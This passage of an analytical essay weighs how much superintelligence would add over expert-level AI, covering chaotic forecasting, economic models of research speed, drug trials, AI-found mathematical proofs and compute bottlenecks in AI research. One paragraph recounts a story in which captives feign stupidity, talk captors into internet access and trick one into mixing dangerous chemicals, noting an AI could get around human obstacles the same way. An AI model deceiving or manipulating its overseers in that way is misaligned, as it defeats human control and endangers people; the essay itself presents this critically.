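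If he is right, automating physical work takes money and ordinary engineering rather than new insights, so expert-level AI could do it. His forecast supports the case for full automation more than the case for superintelligence. Superhuman ability would matter more if he is wrong and good robot hands require ideas that engineers have missed so far. Even then, superhuman ability would not help with tasks that people insist on having done by a person, and new robots would still need factories and power.

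### Coordination and persuasion

Sometimes the bottleneck is organisation rather than technology. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease was still killing large numbers of people when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967. The campaign succeeded within about ten years, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it, and partly because health workers had learned to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it instead of trying to reach entire populations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) suggests that superintelligence could advise leaders on the likely consequences of major decisions and help countries avoid war.

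Smallpox was an easy case in one respect, since almost nobody gained from keeping it. Better advice does much less when people's interests really conflict or when they don't trust the adviser. The humans in Yudkowsky's story also use deception. They pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and trick one alien into mixing dangerous chemicals. An AI could get around human obstacles the same way, but few people would consider the result a benefit.

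Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, doubt that even a superintelligence could control people so precisely. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically. If whole brains do too, which scientists have not settled, some human reactions would be impossible to predict. But an advertiser can do well without knowing how any particular customer will react, because predicting the average reaction is often enough.

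### Why precision buys so little foresight

Heninger and Johnson distinguish two reasons why a superintelligence might barely outperform people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or too hard for anyone to do well, however intelligent, as with long-range forecasting of a chaotic system.

Suppose that an error in a forecast doubles every *d* days. An initial error *e* then grows to *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches *E*, it is useful for

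*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

days. Halving the initial error adds *d* days, however small the error already was. The first doubling of precision and the twentieth therefore add the same amount of foresight, although the twentieth is usually far harder to achieve.

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the others. Because the discs are curved, two balls that start slightly apart leave the first disc at slightly different angles, and the distance between them grows at least fivefold by the next disc. A player who can place the ball to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces before the error reaches the radius of a disc. A thousand times more precision allows about six bounces, and another thousandfold improvement allows about ten. With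 an error the size of an atom, the player can predict just under twelve. Quantum mechanics prevents even a superintelligence from doing much better.

Real weather may be even less predictable than the formula implies. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones. If so, each doubling of precision would extend forecasts by less than the last, and no amount of precision would extend them past a fixed limit, which meteorologists usually put at about two weeks. Forecasts of day-to-day weather are now useful for about ten days. A 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues found that reducing the initial error tenfold would add about five days, or roughly a day and a half per doubling of precision.

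The two-week limit is now in some doubt. For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the initial state given to GraphCast until its forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and in a smaller set of forecasts some skill lasted for 33 days. But they had to know the later weather to find these starting states, and nobody knows how to find them in advance. The study is also not a conclusive test of Lorenz's limit, because GraphCast divided the world into squares about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, which is too coarse for the small features where he expected errors to grow fastest.

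The adjusted starting states may also have corrected for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim used them in a different AI weather model, the error fell by 21 per cent at most. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) found that adjusting the model instead of the starting state improved the forecasts by a similar amount. Some of the forecast error that seems to come from chaos may therefore come from flaws in the models, which greater intelligence could reduce.

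### Controlling or avoiding the unpredictable

Good pinball players stay away from the chaotic part of the board instead of trying to predict twelve bounces. As AI Impacts explains, they catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. In a comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader made the same point about AI, suggesting that people ask it for plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things.

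Another option is to change the system. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but engineers can hold it upright by vibrating it fast enough. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* uses this example and adds that the argument from chaos would also rule out human achievements, since people face the same chaos. The ceiling on ability depends on how many regularities people have yet to discover, and according to the essay there is no reason to expect only a few. This is a good answer to the claim that chaos proves a low ceiling on ability in general, but it gives no reason to expect many regularities either.

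Chaos can help with control, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) describes a highly simplified model of the atmosphere in which slight, well-timed pushes produced a very different outcome. It suggests that similar pushes might one day divert storms, but the model does not include the physics of cloud seeding or any other real method. This kind of control also requires knowing the system's current state and predicting a little way ahead.

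Forecasting a short way ahead is often enough. Millner and Heyen (2021) show in *Prediction* that short-term forecasts can partly replace long-term ones when people can adjust their decisions as they go. A driver who can see the next hundred metres and steer does not need to memorise every bend before setting out. Decisions about where to build a dam or whether to release a modified insect into the wild are harder to correct. For irreversible choices that depend on a chaotic system, superintelligence may do little better than expert-level AI. AI Impacts similarly notes that people using narrow AI tools might not be far behind a superintelligence at skills with a low ceiling.

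### Time gained and level gained

People invented the balance, synthetic ammonia and the sewing machine, so these examples show that good ideas can overcome bottlenecks, but not that any idea is permanently beyond human experts. If expert-level AI would eventually find everything superintelligence finds, the benefit of superintelligence is the time it saves.

Whether more copies of an AI can replace a smarter one depends on whether the parts of a problem can be tested separately. Suppose a cure requires ten insights, and an expert-level AI finds each one in 1 of every 100 attempts, while a superintelligence finds it in 1 of every 10. If researchers can test each insight separately, the expert-level AI needs about 1,000 attempts in total and the superintelligence about 100, so ten times as many copies would make up the difference. But if a test succeeds only when all ten insights are right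 at once, the expert-level AI needs about 10^20 attempts and the superintelligence about 10^10. The expert-level AI would then need ten billion times as many copies to keep up, so in practice it would never find the cure.

Most engineering is closer to the first case, because a slightly better battery is already useful and shows its designers that they are on the right track. Some deep theories may be closer to the second. Existing models don't help much in deciding how common each case is. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that recent models of AI improving itself mostly measure its computing efficiency, so they describe a growing amount of AI labour rather than increasing intelligence.

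Even just getting a result sooner can be very valuable. Amodei said in an August 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and superintelligence would find a cure in two years while expert-level AI would take ten. If the cure saves every patient as soon as it is available, finding it eight years earlier saves eight million lives.

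| Assumption | Cure with expert-level AI | Cure with superintelligence | Lives saved by superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is the only delay | Year 10 | Year 2 | 8 million |
| Both cures then need five years of trials | Year 15 | Year 7 | 8 million |
| Six of the ten years are experiments that nobody can shorten | Year 10 | Year 6 at best | At most 4 million |
| Expert-level AI never finds the cure | Never | Year 2 | 1 million a year from then on |

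The gain from superintelligence stays the same if slow trials delay both cures equally. It shrinks only when the slow steps are part of the search that superintelligence would otherwise shorten. In the first three rows, both kinds of AI eventually end the disease, and from then on the death rate is the same whichever was used. Superintelligence achieves a permanently better result only in the last row.

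While an economy is growing, reaching each level of income sooner also makes it richer at any given date. A country that is always eight years ahead of where it would otherwise have been is 17 per cent richer if it grows at 2 per cent a year, and more than four times as rich if it grows at 20 per cent. The advantage disappears only if the country would eventually reach the same income ceiling either way.

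### What a delay would cost

Bostrom starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only alternative is never to build it, launching it immediately increases the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. When waiting makes the launch safer, a delay is usually best in his models, but mostly one of less than ten years. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full use.

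These figures overstate the value of going beyond expert-level AI, because Bostrom mostly compares superintelligence with medicine much like today's. He doubts that AI just short of his threshold would quickly reduce deaths, since new treatments need long trials and time to reach everyone. Treatments developed by superintelligence would presumably need testing and distribution too, but in his model, mortality falls as soon as superintelligence arrives.

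Effective medicine from expert-level AI would weaken the case for hurrying to superintelligence. In one scenario Bostrom considers, people are confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They could then postpone superintelligence for fifty years, and fewer people would die during the delay than now die in ten years. If expert-level AI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 700 years, his simple comparison would justify accepting a risk of at most 50 per cent to get superintelligence, instead of 97 per cent.

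Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs humanity's consumption against extinction over an unlimited future. That planner would accept a one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28 per cent. Much of the gap between this figure and Bostrom's 97 per cent comes from the value judgements built into each model, so neither figure is much evidence of how capable superintelligence would be.

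In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how much customers would lose if development slowed between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. Under his plan, a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows its original development path, some months late. He adopts the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that developing at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, one version reduces the risk to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. They lose all of the value in the first two years, but most of the five-year value comes later because computing power quadruples every year. If safety research has the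 productivity that best fits the group's judgements, the version with the smallest loss delays development by 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value.

Gan's estimate covers the services AI companies sell but not the benefit of finding cures sooner. At the death rate Bostrom uses, about 39 million people would die during a 7.5-month delay. The harm from the delay would depend on how many of them superintelligence could have saved.

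## How far intelligence can replace experiments

Superintelligence's lead over expert-level AI in finding a cure would depend largely on experiments. Either could read the whole medical literature in a day. If a drug trial then took three years, superintelligence would find a cure sooner only by picking a better drug to test or finding a way to do without the trial.

### What a research budget buys

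Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research in any field, from cancer drugs to software. Jones is an economist at Northwestern University who wrote the 2019 chapter on automation and cost disease with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. His model divides research into tasks and has three parameters. The first, γ, is the share of tasks that AI or other machines do. The second, *C*, is how much more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person at those tasks. The third, θ, measures the strength of the bottlenecks and plays the same role as *ρ* in Kording and Marinescu's model. Every task is essential when θ is below 0, and a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5.

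A laboratory with a fixed budget divides it among the tasks so as to progress as fast as possible. Compared with a laboratory that uses only people, its speed is

(γ*C*^(−*b*) + 1 − γ)^(−1/*b*)

where *b* = θ/(θ−1), or one half when θ is −1. Suppose that AI does half the tasks and is ten times as cost-effective as people. *C*^(−1/2) is then 0.316, the bracket comes to 0.658, and research moves 1/0.658², or about 2.3, times as fast.

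| AI's cost-effectiveness compared with people | Speed of progress | AI's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 24% |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0% |

The last column also gives the return to slightly better AI. If a laboratory spends 24 per cent of its budget on AI and the AI becomes 1 per cent more cost-effective, the laboratory can buy the same AI work as before and save 0.24 per cent of its budget. Spending that money across all the tasks speeds up research by 0.24 per cent. Each 1 per cent improvement in AI therefore speeds up research by 1 per cent times AI's share of spending. That share falls as AI improves, because the laboratory needs only a limited amount of the cheap work and spends its savings on more expensive tasks. Marginal returns to intelligence are hard to observe directly, but under this model a laboratory could calculate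 them from its spending records.

The speeds in the table follow from Benjamin Jones's formula, though his own example starts from research in which machines already do some of the work, rather than from all-human research. Machines, buildings and materials account for about a third of research spending in rich countries. With a θ of −1, making all of these infinitely productive would multiply the speed of research by 2.25. If machines do half the tasks, their one-third share of spending implies that they are already four times as cost-effective as people and that research runs at 1.78 times the all-human speed. Multiplying 1.78 by 2.25 gives the same ceiling of 4 times the all-human speed.

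Benjamin Jones's talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026) gives a lower figure for what looks like the same case. He said that infinite productivity at half the tasks would only double progress. That calculation keeps the same split of the budget between tasks. If the laboratory moves the money it used to spend on AI to the remaining human tasks, it can do twice as much of each, and progress doubles again.

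Much of the one-third share pays for things AI cannot replace, such as centrifuges, chemicals and buildings. If AI could do only half of this non-human work, research would speed up by just 44 per cent, even if AI were infinitely productive at that half. Benjamin Jones does not think this would be disappointing, because a similar acceleration across the economy, from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent productivity growth a year, would make people about 47 times as productive after 150 years instead of 15 times.

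### More tasks or better work

Better AI is worth much more in a field where it can do nearly all the tasks. The next table applies the same formula, with θ = −1, to different shares of automated tasks.

| Share of tasks AI does | Speed if AI is 10 times as cost-effective as people | 100 times | Unlimited | Last speed divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 4.2 | 9.5 | 16 | 3.8 |
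| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 | 15 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 84 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |

Expert-level AI might plausibly do its tasks at a tenth of the human cost. On that assumption, the last column shows the most that superintelligence could add by doing the same tasks better. Superintelligence could multiply the speed of research by less than two where half of the work needs hands and instruments, and by at most about a thousand where computers can do 99 per cent of the work.

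Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI takes over matters more than how intelligent it is. With his one-third share, even a very intelligent AI can't produce a tenfold acceleration until it takes over about half the tasks that people still do. If it takes over 80 per cent of them, machines about ten times better than today's are enough. The conclusion follows from his formula, but he treats the range of tasks and the quality of the work as independent, and a superintelligence might extend the range itself.

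His main evidence that θ is about −1 comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technical fields separately and found a θ below 0 in all of them, with a median near −1. But they compared teams of different people, not laboratories with different machines, so they measured how much a weak colleague holds back a strong one. A slow experiment may hold back a fast theorist more or less than that.

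He also argues, much as Charles Jones does with his matrix example, that statistical software vastly outperforms people but has not visibly sped up economics, though he admits that progress in economics is hard to measure. The example is also weak evidence about instruments that open up new questions. Biologists could not have discovered bacteria without microscopes, however long they tried.

The economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) raises a related difficulty in a published comment on the paper. According to Benjamin Jones, she observes that computers transformed some central tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work there. New tools create new tasks for people, so γ may stay well below 1 even after machines take over every task on today's list. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from a list of current tasks. But a field can make a great deal of progress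 while γ stays the same, since many of the new tasks in particle physics exist because physicists can now ask questions that were out of reach in 1950.

In what Benjamin Jones calls "double bottlenecks", the slowest tasks hold back each field of research, and the industries with the slowest research hold back growth across the economy. Suppose productivity grows by 1 per cent a year in every industry, and AI then permanently quadruples that rate in industries that account for half of all spending. Overall growth rises to 2.5 per cent instead of 4, and the Baumol effect then slowly lowers it. If σ between industries is 0.5, growth is still about 2 per cent after fifty years. Gains in health are limited in a similar way, because someone cured of cancer may soon die of heart disease or dementia.

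In the model, a laboratory that spends twice as much on experiments gets twice as many, and it never has to wait for one result before planning the next. Accounting for the time taken by experiments that must run one after another therefore requires a different kind of model.

### Choosing better tests

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer and the University of Tartu simulates a researcher who tests ideas one at a time. Each test takes the same time, however intelligent the researcher is. Luuk represents intelligence by β, the probability that the researcher picks the best idea available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*, the share of untested ideas that are useful. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore β + (1−β)*r*.

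Luuk gives an ordinary researcher a β of 0.1 and a superintelligence a β of 0.9. If half of all ideas are good, their chances of success are 55 and 95 per cent, so the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in twenty is good, the chances are 14.5 and 90.5 per cent, and it is 6.2 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, its advantage approaches a limit of nine times (0.9/0.1).

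Luuk then ran simulations in which some ideas become testable only after others have succeeded. These are the average times until the researcher has found everything there is to find, over 100 runs each:

| Problem | Time per test | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligence | Perfect chooser (β = 1) | Advantage of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, few useless ideas | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times |
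| Digital, many useless ideas | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Physical, many useless ideas | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |

Even a researcher who always chose the best available idea would need 902 units of time for the physical problem and 9.4 for the digital one. Longer tests account for nearly all of the difference, although the ideas in the physical problem also depend on one another in more complicated ways. Luuk concludes that slow tests set a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

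Luuk's figures also support a more hopeful conclusion, that superintelligence saves more time where experiments are slower. Slow tests lengthen the work of both researchers but barely change the ratio between their times, so better choices save more time. If one unit is a day, the ordinary researcher needs 24 years for the physical problem and the superintelligence less than three. On the digital problem, the superintelligence saves only 80 days.

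However, the size of this advantage is an assumption, because nobody has measured β for human experts or for a superintelligence. If experts already picked the best experiment half the time, raising β to 0.9 would make the search less than twice as fast. The simulations show where the gain from choosing well runs out, but not how far today's researchers are from that point.

Luuk also assumes that intelligence cannot invent faster tests, and calls this the strongest assumption in the model. He argues, correctly, that a new method is itself an idea that someone has to test, but researchers only have to develop and test the method once, and they benefit every time they use it. Suppose a project needs ten tests in a row and each takes a year. If a team spends two years developing a method that cuts each test to a month, it finishes in less than three years instead of ten. Luuk concedes that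 better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out, so the 902 units are a minimum only if researchers have to keep using the same instruments.

### Faster tests and unnecessary ones

Intelligence has already replaced some experiments. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, predicts many of these shapes by computer. But it depended on earlier experiments, because it learned from shapes that biologists had measured and collected in a public archive over half a century.

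Predictions of this kind are less accurate where measurements are sparse. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of the flexible loops that antibodies use to bind their targets. Few of these loops are in the training data, so models predict their shapes poorly. Computer screening can also mislead. When the developers of BindCraft, a program for designing proteins, used a newer version of AlphaFold to check candidate designs, a substantial proportion of those it approved failed in the laboratory. A superintelligence might extract more from the same data, but it would still need some way of learning about loops that nobody has measured.

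Researchers can also run far more tests at once. Ding describes one project that produced about 776,000 measurements of protein stability and another that probed about two million RNA sequences. Luuk's model of a researcher who runs one test at a time is much too pessimistic for such work. But these methods depend on handling huge numbers of molecules together, and there is no similar way to test a million drugs on human patients.

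Automated laboratories, in which software chooses each experiment and robots carry it out, shorten the time between tests. Ding's examples include SAMPLE, which designs, makes and tests proteins, and Clio, which mixes battery electrolytes and measures their properties. Clio's developers reported in 2022 that it had found six promising fast-charging mixtures in 42 experiments over two working days. Testing mixtures at random with the same robot would have taken about six times as long, which is well within the range of Luuk's multipliers. But a battery maker still has to find out whether a mixture survives years of charging, which two days of measurements cannot show.

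Most automated laboratories still need people. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes GALILEO, a system that looks for peptide drugs, which are short chains of the building blocks of proteins. It combines AI reasoning and robotic synthesis with tests that scientists do by hand. Over five rounds, the results changed which targets it pursued and how it designed the next molecules, and led to a general design rule for such peptides. This is evidence that AI can learn from its own experiments, but it doesn't show that AI needs fewer experiments than a good human team.

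In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory expects automated laboratories to help most where samples and procedures can be standardised, and less with large facilities, fieldwork and unique observations. He imagines a search for a material that can withstand extreme conditions. AI proposes ten thousand recipes, and simulations cut them to forty. The programme chooses six to make, but its instruments can test only two. More proposals would not help this programme, but better simulations might, if they made it more likely that the right recipe was one of the two tested.

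Expert-level AI could provide much of this acceleration, since running a robot all night and keeping careful records of failures don't require superhuman insight. Ding cites a materials chemistry project in which a model trained on old laboratory records, including failed reactions, chose conditions that worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for human experts. Superintelligence would add most by inventing the next method that reduces a year of separate tests to an afternoon's work.

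### From an idea to an approved drug

Medicine is the field where intelligence has the hardest time replacing experiments. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10^33 possible drug-like molecules. Chemists can never try them all, so a good choice at the start helps a lot, but the chosen molecule still needs years of tests. The table shows the usual route in the United States. The times for the trial phases and the final review are averages from a study of the years 2011 to 2020 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association. The times for the earlier stages are rougher estimates.

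| Step | Usual time | Serial time | Rules | Effect of a better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design a molecule | 2.5–4 years | Making and testing each batch | Few | Fewer batches |
| Test safety in animals | 1–2 years | Months of dosing | Minimum dosing periods, up to nine months for long-term medicines | Fewer failures, same dosing period |
| Get permission to test in people | 30 days | None | The whole wait | None |
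| Phase 1: safety in people | 2.3 years | Watching for harm at each dose | Safety checks before raising the dose | Fewer failures |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit | 3.6 years | Waiting for the disease to respond | Ethical and safety oversight | Fewer failures, smaller trials |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit | 3.3 years | Following patients | Agreed standards of proof | Smaller and sometimes shorter trials |
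| Official review | 1.3 years | Very little | Nearly all of it | Fewer questions to answer |

Only part of the time in the trial phases is serial. Recruiting patients often takes longer than treating them, but a company can recruit faster by paying more hospitals to take part. Companies also pause between phases to analyse results and raise money.

Better candidates would help most by failing less often. In the same study, 52 per cent of drugs passed Phase 1, 29 per cent of those passed Phase 2, and about 8 per cent of all drugs that entered trials reached the market. Suppose a company tests candidates for a disease one after another, and two fail at the end of Phase 2 before the third succeeds. Patients wait more than 22 years from the start of the first trial. If the first candidate had succeeded, they would have waited 10.5 years, even with each trial taking just as long.

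The company could also save those twelve years by testing all three candidates at once, which takes money and volunteers but no extra intelligence. Expert-level AI could supply the three candidates. The argument for superintelligence is stronger for diseases such as Alzheimer's, where many candidates have failed and researchers may be missing an idea about the cause.

A drug with a large effect also needs less testing. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. The leukaemia drug imatinib entered its first human trial in 1998 and won American approval in 2001, less than three years later. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took the higher doses. An effect that large was clear without studying thousands of people for years. A superintelligence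 that could find a drug this effective for every cancer would get them through trials much faster than the averages suggest.

The COVID-19 vaccines show how much time people can save without a better vaccine candidate. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Design took two of the 342 days between publication and authorisation, so even an infinitely intelligent designer could have saved at most two days.

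Yet testing in people took nine months instead of the usual ten years. Governments paid for factories before the results were in, companies overlapped the trial phases, and the virus spread so fast that the trials quickly recorded enough infections. In the trial of the rival vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who received the vaccine. So most of the usual ten years is not serial time, at least for a vaccine that works well against a common infection. But regulators still wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose, and more money could not have shortened that wait.

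Intelligence could have saved more time before the pandemic. The vaccine relied on a way to stop messenger RNA from provoking inflammation, which researchers published in 2005. It also relied on a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape, which others developed for a related virus about a decade later. Better researchers might have had both ideas sooner, but an estimate that counts only the time saved after January 2020 would leave out this benefit.

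So far, AI has mainly shortened the stage in the first row of the table. Insilico Medicine used it to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. The company says it had a drug candidate after 18 months, in early 2021. In a later trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. On 9 September 2026, the company gave the drug to the first patient in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. In Insilico's announcement, the lead investigator said that approval would take another three to four years if all went well.

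Patients would then get rentosertib about nine years after Insilico had its candidate. If a superintelligence had designed the same molecule in an afternoon, they would get it at most 18 months sooner. To save much more time, it would have had to design a drug with an effect strong enough to prove in shorter trials.

Too few AI-discovered drugs have been through trials to tell whether AI picks better ones. In a 2024 survey, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1, a much higher rate than usual. If that rate held and later phases stayed the same, companies would need to start trials of about 8 candidates for each approved drug instead of 13. But in Phase 2, where companies learn whether they have understood the disease, 4 of 10 had passed, and that sample is too small to distinguish the result from the usual 29 per cent. Many of the molecules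 also acted on targets that biologists already knew well, which may have made them more likely to pass.

### Research that fits inside a computer

Research in pure mathematics doesn't have to wait for physical experiments, such as growing cells. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

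In the same month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting each of many variables to true or false so that a list of short conditions holds. It said that the time to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and many proofs that other problems are hard depended on it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that its model found the core of a faster method on 16 October without human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement, so people could follow and improve the idea once they had it.

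DeBardeleben describes the volume of such work in a paper that predates both results. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks of 126 types. By 7 October 2026, contributors had broken its records 192 times that year, far more often than in earlier years. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and it produced 722 manuscripts. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by a publicly available version of ChatGPT.

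Benjamin Jones's formula would lead us to expect this. When machines can do nearly all the tasks in a field, better machines bring enormous gains, and a year earlier he had named pure mathematics and software as likely examples. The results are also the best evidence so far that useful ability extends beyond the human level. Specialists had worked on local smoothing for 35 years, so more time for people of the same ability had not been enough. It is harder to tell whether the models succeeded through deeper insight or through speed and wide reading. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents to show that solutions of the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, which suggests that the number of agents matters too.

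Mathematics also has slow steps. DeBardeleben expects formal checking, expert review and correction to become the bottleneck as AI produces more results than people can absorb. A proof in Lean needs much less review because a computer has checked the logic. But an engineer still has to understand a theorem to use it. And a new method for very large cases of 3-SAT may not help a company with the cases it meets in practice.

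Biology combines both kinds of research. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. In October, CNN reported that the discovery was disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but he thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

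The agents could search quickly because biologists had spent decades sequencing DNA and storing the results. But in early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. To find out, someone will have to put them into cells or test tubes and see what happens.

Amodei's example of CRISPR suggests that testing an idea need not take long once someone knows what to look for. Japanese researchers first described CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987. In 2005, several groups reported that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and proposed that bacteria use it to recognise attackers. An experiment with yoghurt bacteria confirmed this in 2007. Biologists therefore took 18 years to reach the right hypothesis and only two to test it. A more intelligent researcher might have shortened the 18 years considerably, but could not have found the match in 1987, because the databases contained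 too few virus sequences.

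## Whether AI has sped up AI research

The dispute about intelligence and experiments may be settled soonest in AI research. AI companies can apply more machine intelligence to their work than anyone else, and they don't have to wait for cells to grow, as biologists do. But a researcher usually has to train a model to learn whether an idea improves it, and training takes scarce computing power. If progress speeds up while computing power grows no faster than before, better thinking has replaced a physical input. If progress doesn't speed up, computing power may be the bottleneck or the AI may be bad at research, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

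### The compute bottleneck

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a member of Google's Gemini team who guessed that ten times more computing power would make the programme about five times faster. AIs doing research would also use computing power, leaving less for experiments. The essay therefore concludes that a company should run no copies of an AI whose ideas are no better than those of its best people.

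If so, expert-level AI would add little to AI research, and any large gain would have to come from superhuman judgement about which experiments to run. That conclusion is too strong, because research takes more than ideas. An AI that writes and debugs the code for one experiment gives a researcher time to plan the next.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the trade-off. Research effort *F* combines computing power for experiments, *K*, with thinking by people or machines, *L*:

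*F* = [*γK*^*ρ* + (1−*γ*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

where *γ* is the weight of computing power and *ρ* = (σ−1)/σ. Kording and Marinescu use the same type of equation for the whole economy. The table shows how much research effort rises if *K* stays fixed and *γ* is one half.

| Increase in thinking | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | None | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
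| 100 times | None | 2.0 times | 10 times | 35 times |
| Unlimited | None | 2 times | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms let a company run more copies of the AI on the same chips, and the copies find still better algorithms. When σ is above 1, this loop can accelerate without new chips, as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. When σ is below 1, the fixed computing power caps research effort, and progress could explode only if each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier. But then a constant number of human researchers could also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

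### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This strong response to price led to an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that computing power and researchers are good substitutes.

Their second version counts experiments, rather than calculations, and includes only those close to the size of the largest models. If a calculation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model needs a hundred times as many, the price of a full-size experiment rises tenfold. In the data, that price rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute. The estimate of σ is −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative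 value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this weakens the second estimate most. The number of full-size experiments a company can run is its research computing divided by its training computing, so they had in effect assumed that this number never changed.

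The right version depends partly on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu include this factor but treat it as constant. An AI that was better than people at learning from small tests would raise it, which would have the same effect as buying more chips. Superhuman ability could therefore ease the bottleneck even if σ were zero.

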